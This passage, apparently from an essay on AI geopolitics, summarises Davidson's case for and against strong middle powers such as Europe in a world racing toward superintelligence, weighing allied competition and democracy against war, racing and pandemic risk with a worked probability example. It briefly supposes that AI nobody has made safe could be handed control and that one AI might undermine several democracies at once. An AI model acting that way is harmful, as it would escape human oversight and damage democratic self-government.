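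Strong allies might also benefit Americans. Davidson expects them to favour competition between American AI companies, which keeps prices low, and to support American democracy, because a democratic America is more likely to remain their ally. They could try different ways of governing a society with superintelligence, and press the United States and China to slow down if development became reckless. Countries that have to bargain with one another also tend to justify their demands with shared principles, which Davidson thinks leads to more ethical agreements.

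Against this, he lists the dangers of having several powerful countries. They may go to war, or race to build dangerous technology and hand control to AI that nobody has made safe. If an attacker with a bioweapon has a large advantage over defenders, more powers mean more places where a disaster can start. Even persuading middle powers to take superintelligence seriously could bring it closer, because some might speed up its development.

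Having more powers makes a worldwide dictatorship less likely but the escape of a deadly engineered virus more likely. Suppose there are five powers, and each has a 20 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is about 0.03 percent, compared with 20 percent if one country rules the world. But if each has a 20 percent chance of letting a virus escape, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. Real failures would not be independent, since the same AI might undermine several democracies at once, so 0.03 percent is too low. Even so, someone who fears tyranny most might want several strong powers, while someone who fears engineered pandemics most might want fewer.

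How much the middle powers would intensify the race depends on what kind of strength they seek. A European project to build superintelligence would add another competitor. Buying chips to run existing models, keeping ASML in European hands and maintaining several suppliers would make Europe harder to coerce without bringing superintelligence much closer. Following Davidson's advice to leave frontier development to others would therefore also reduce the risk from racing.
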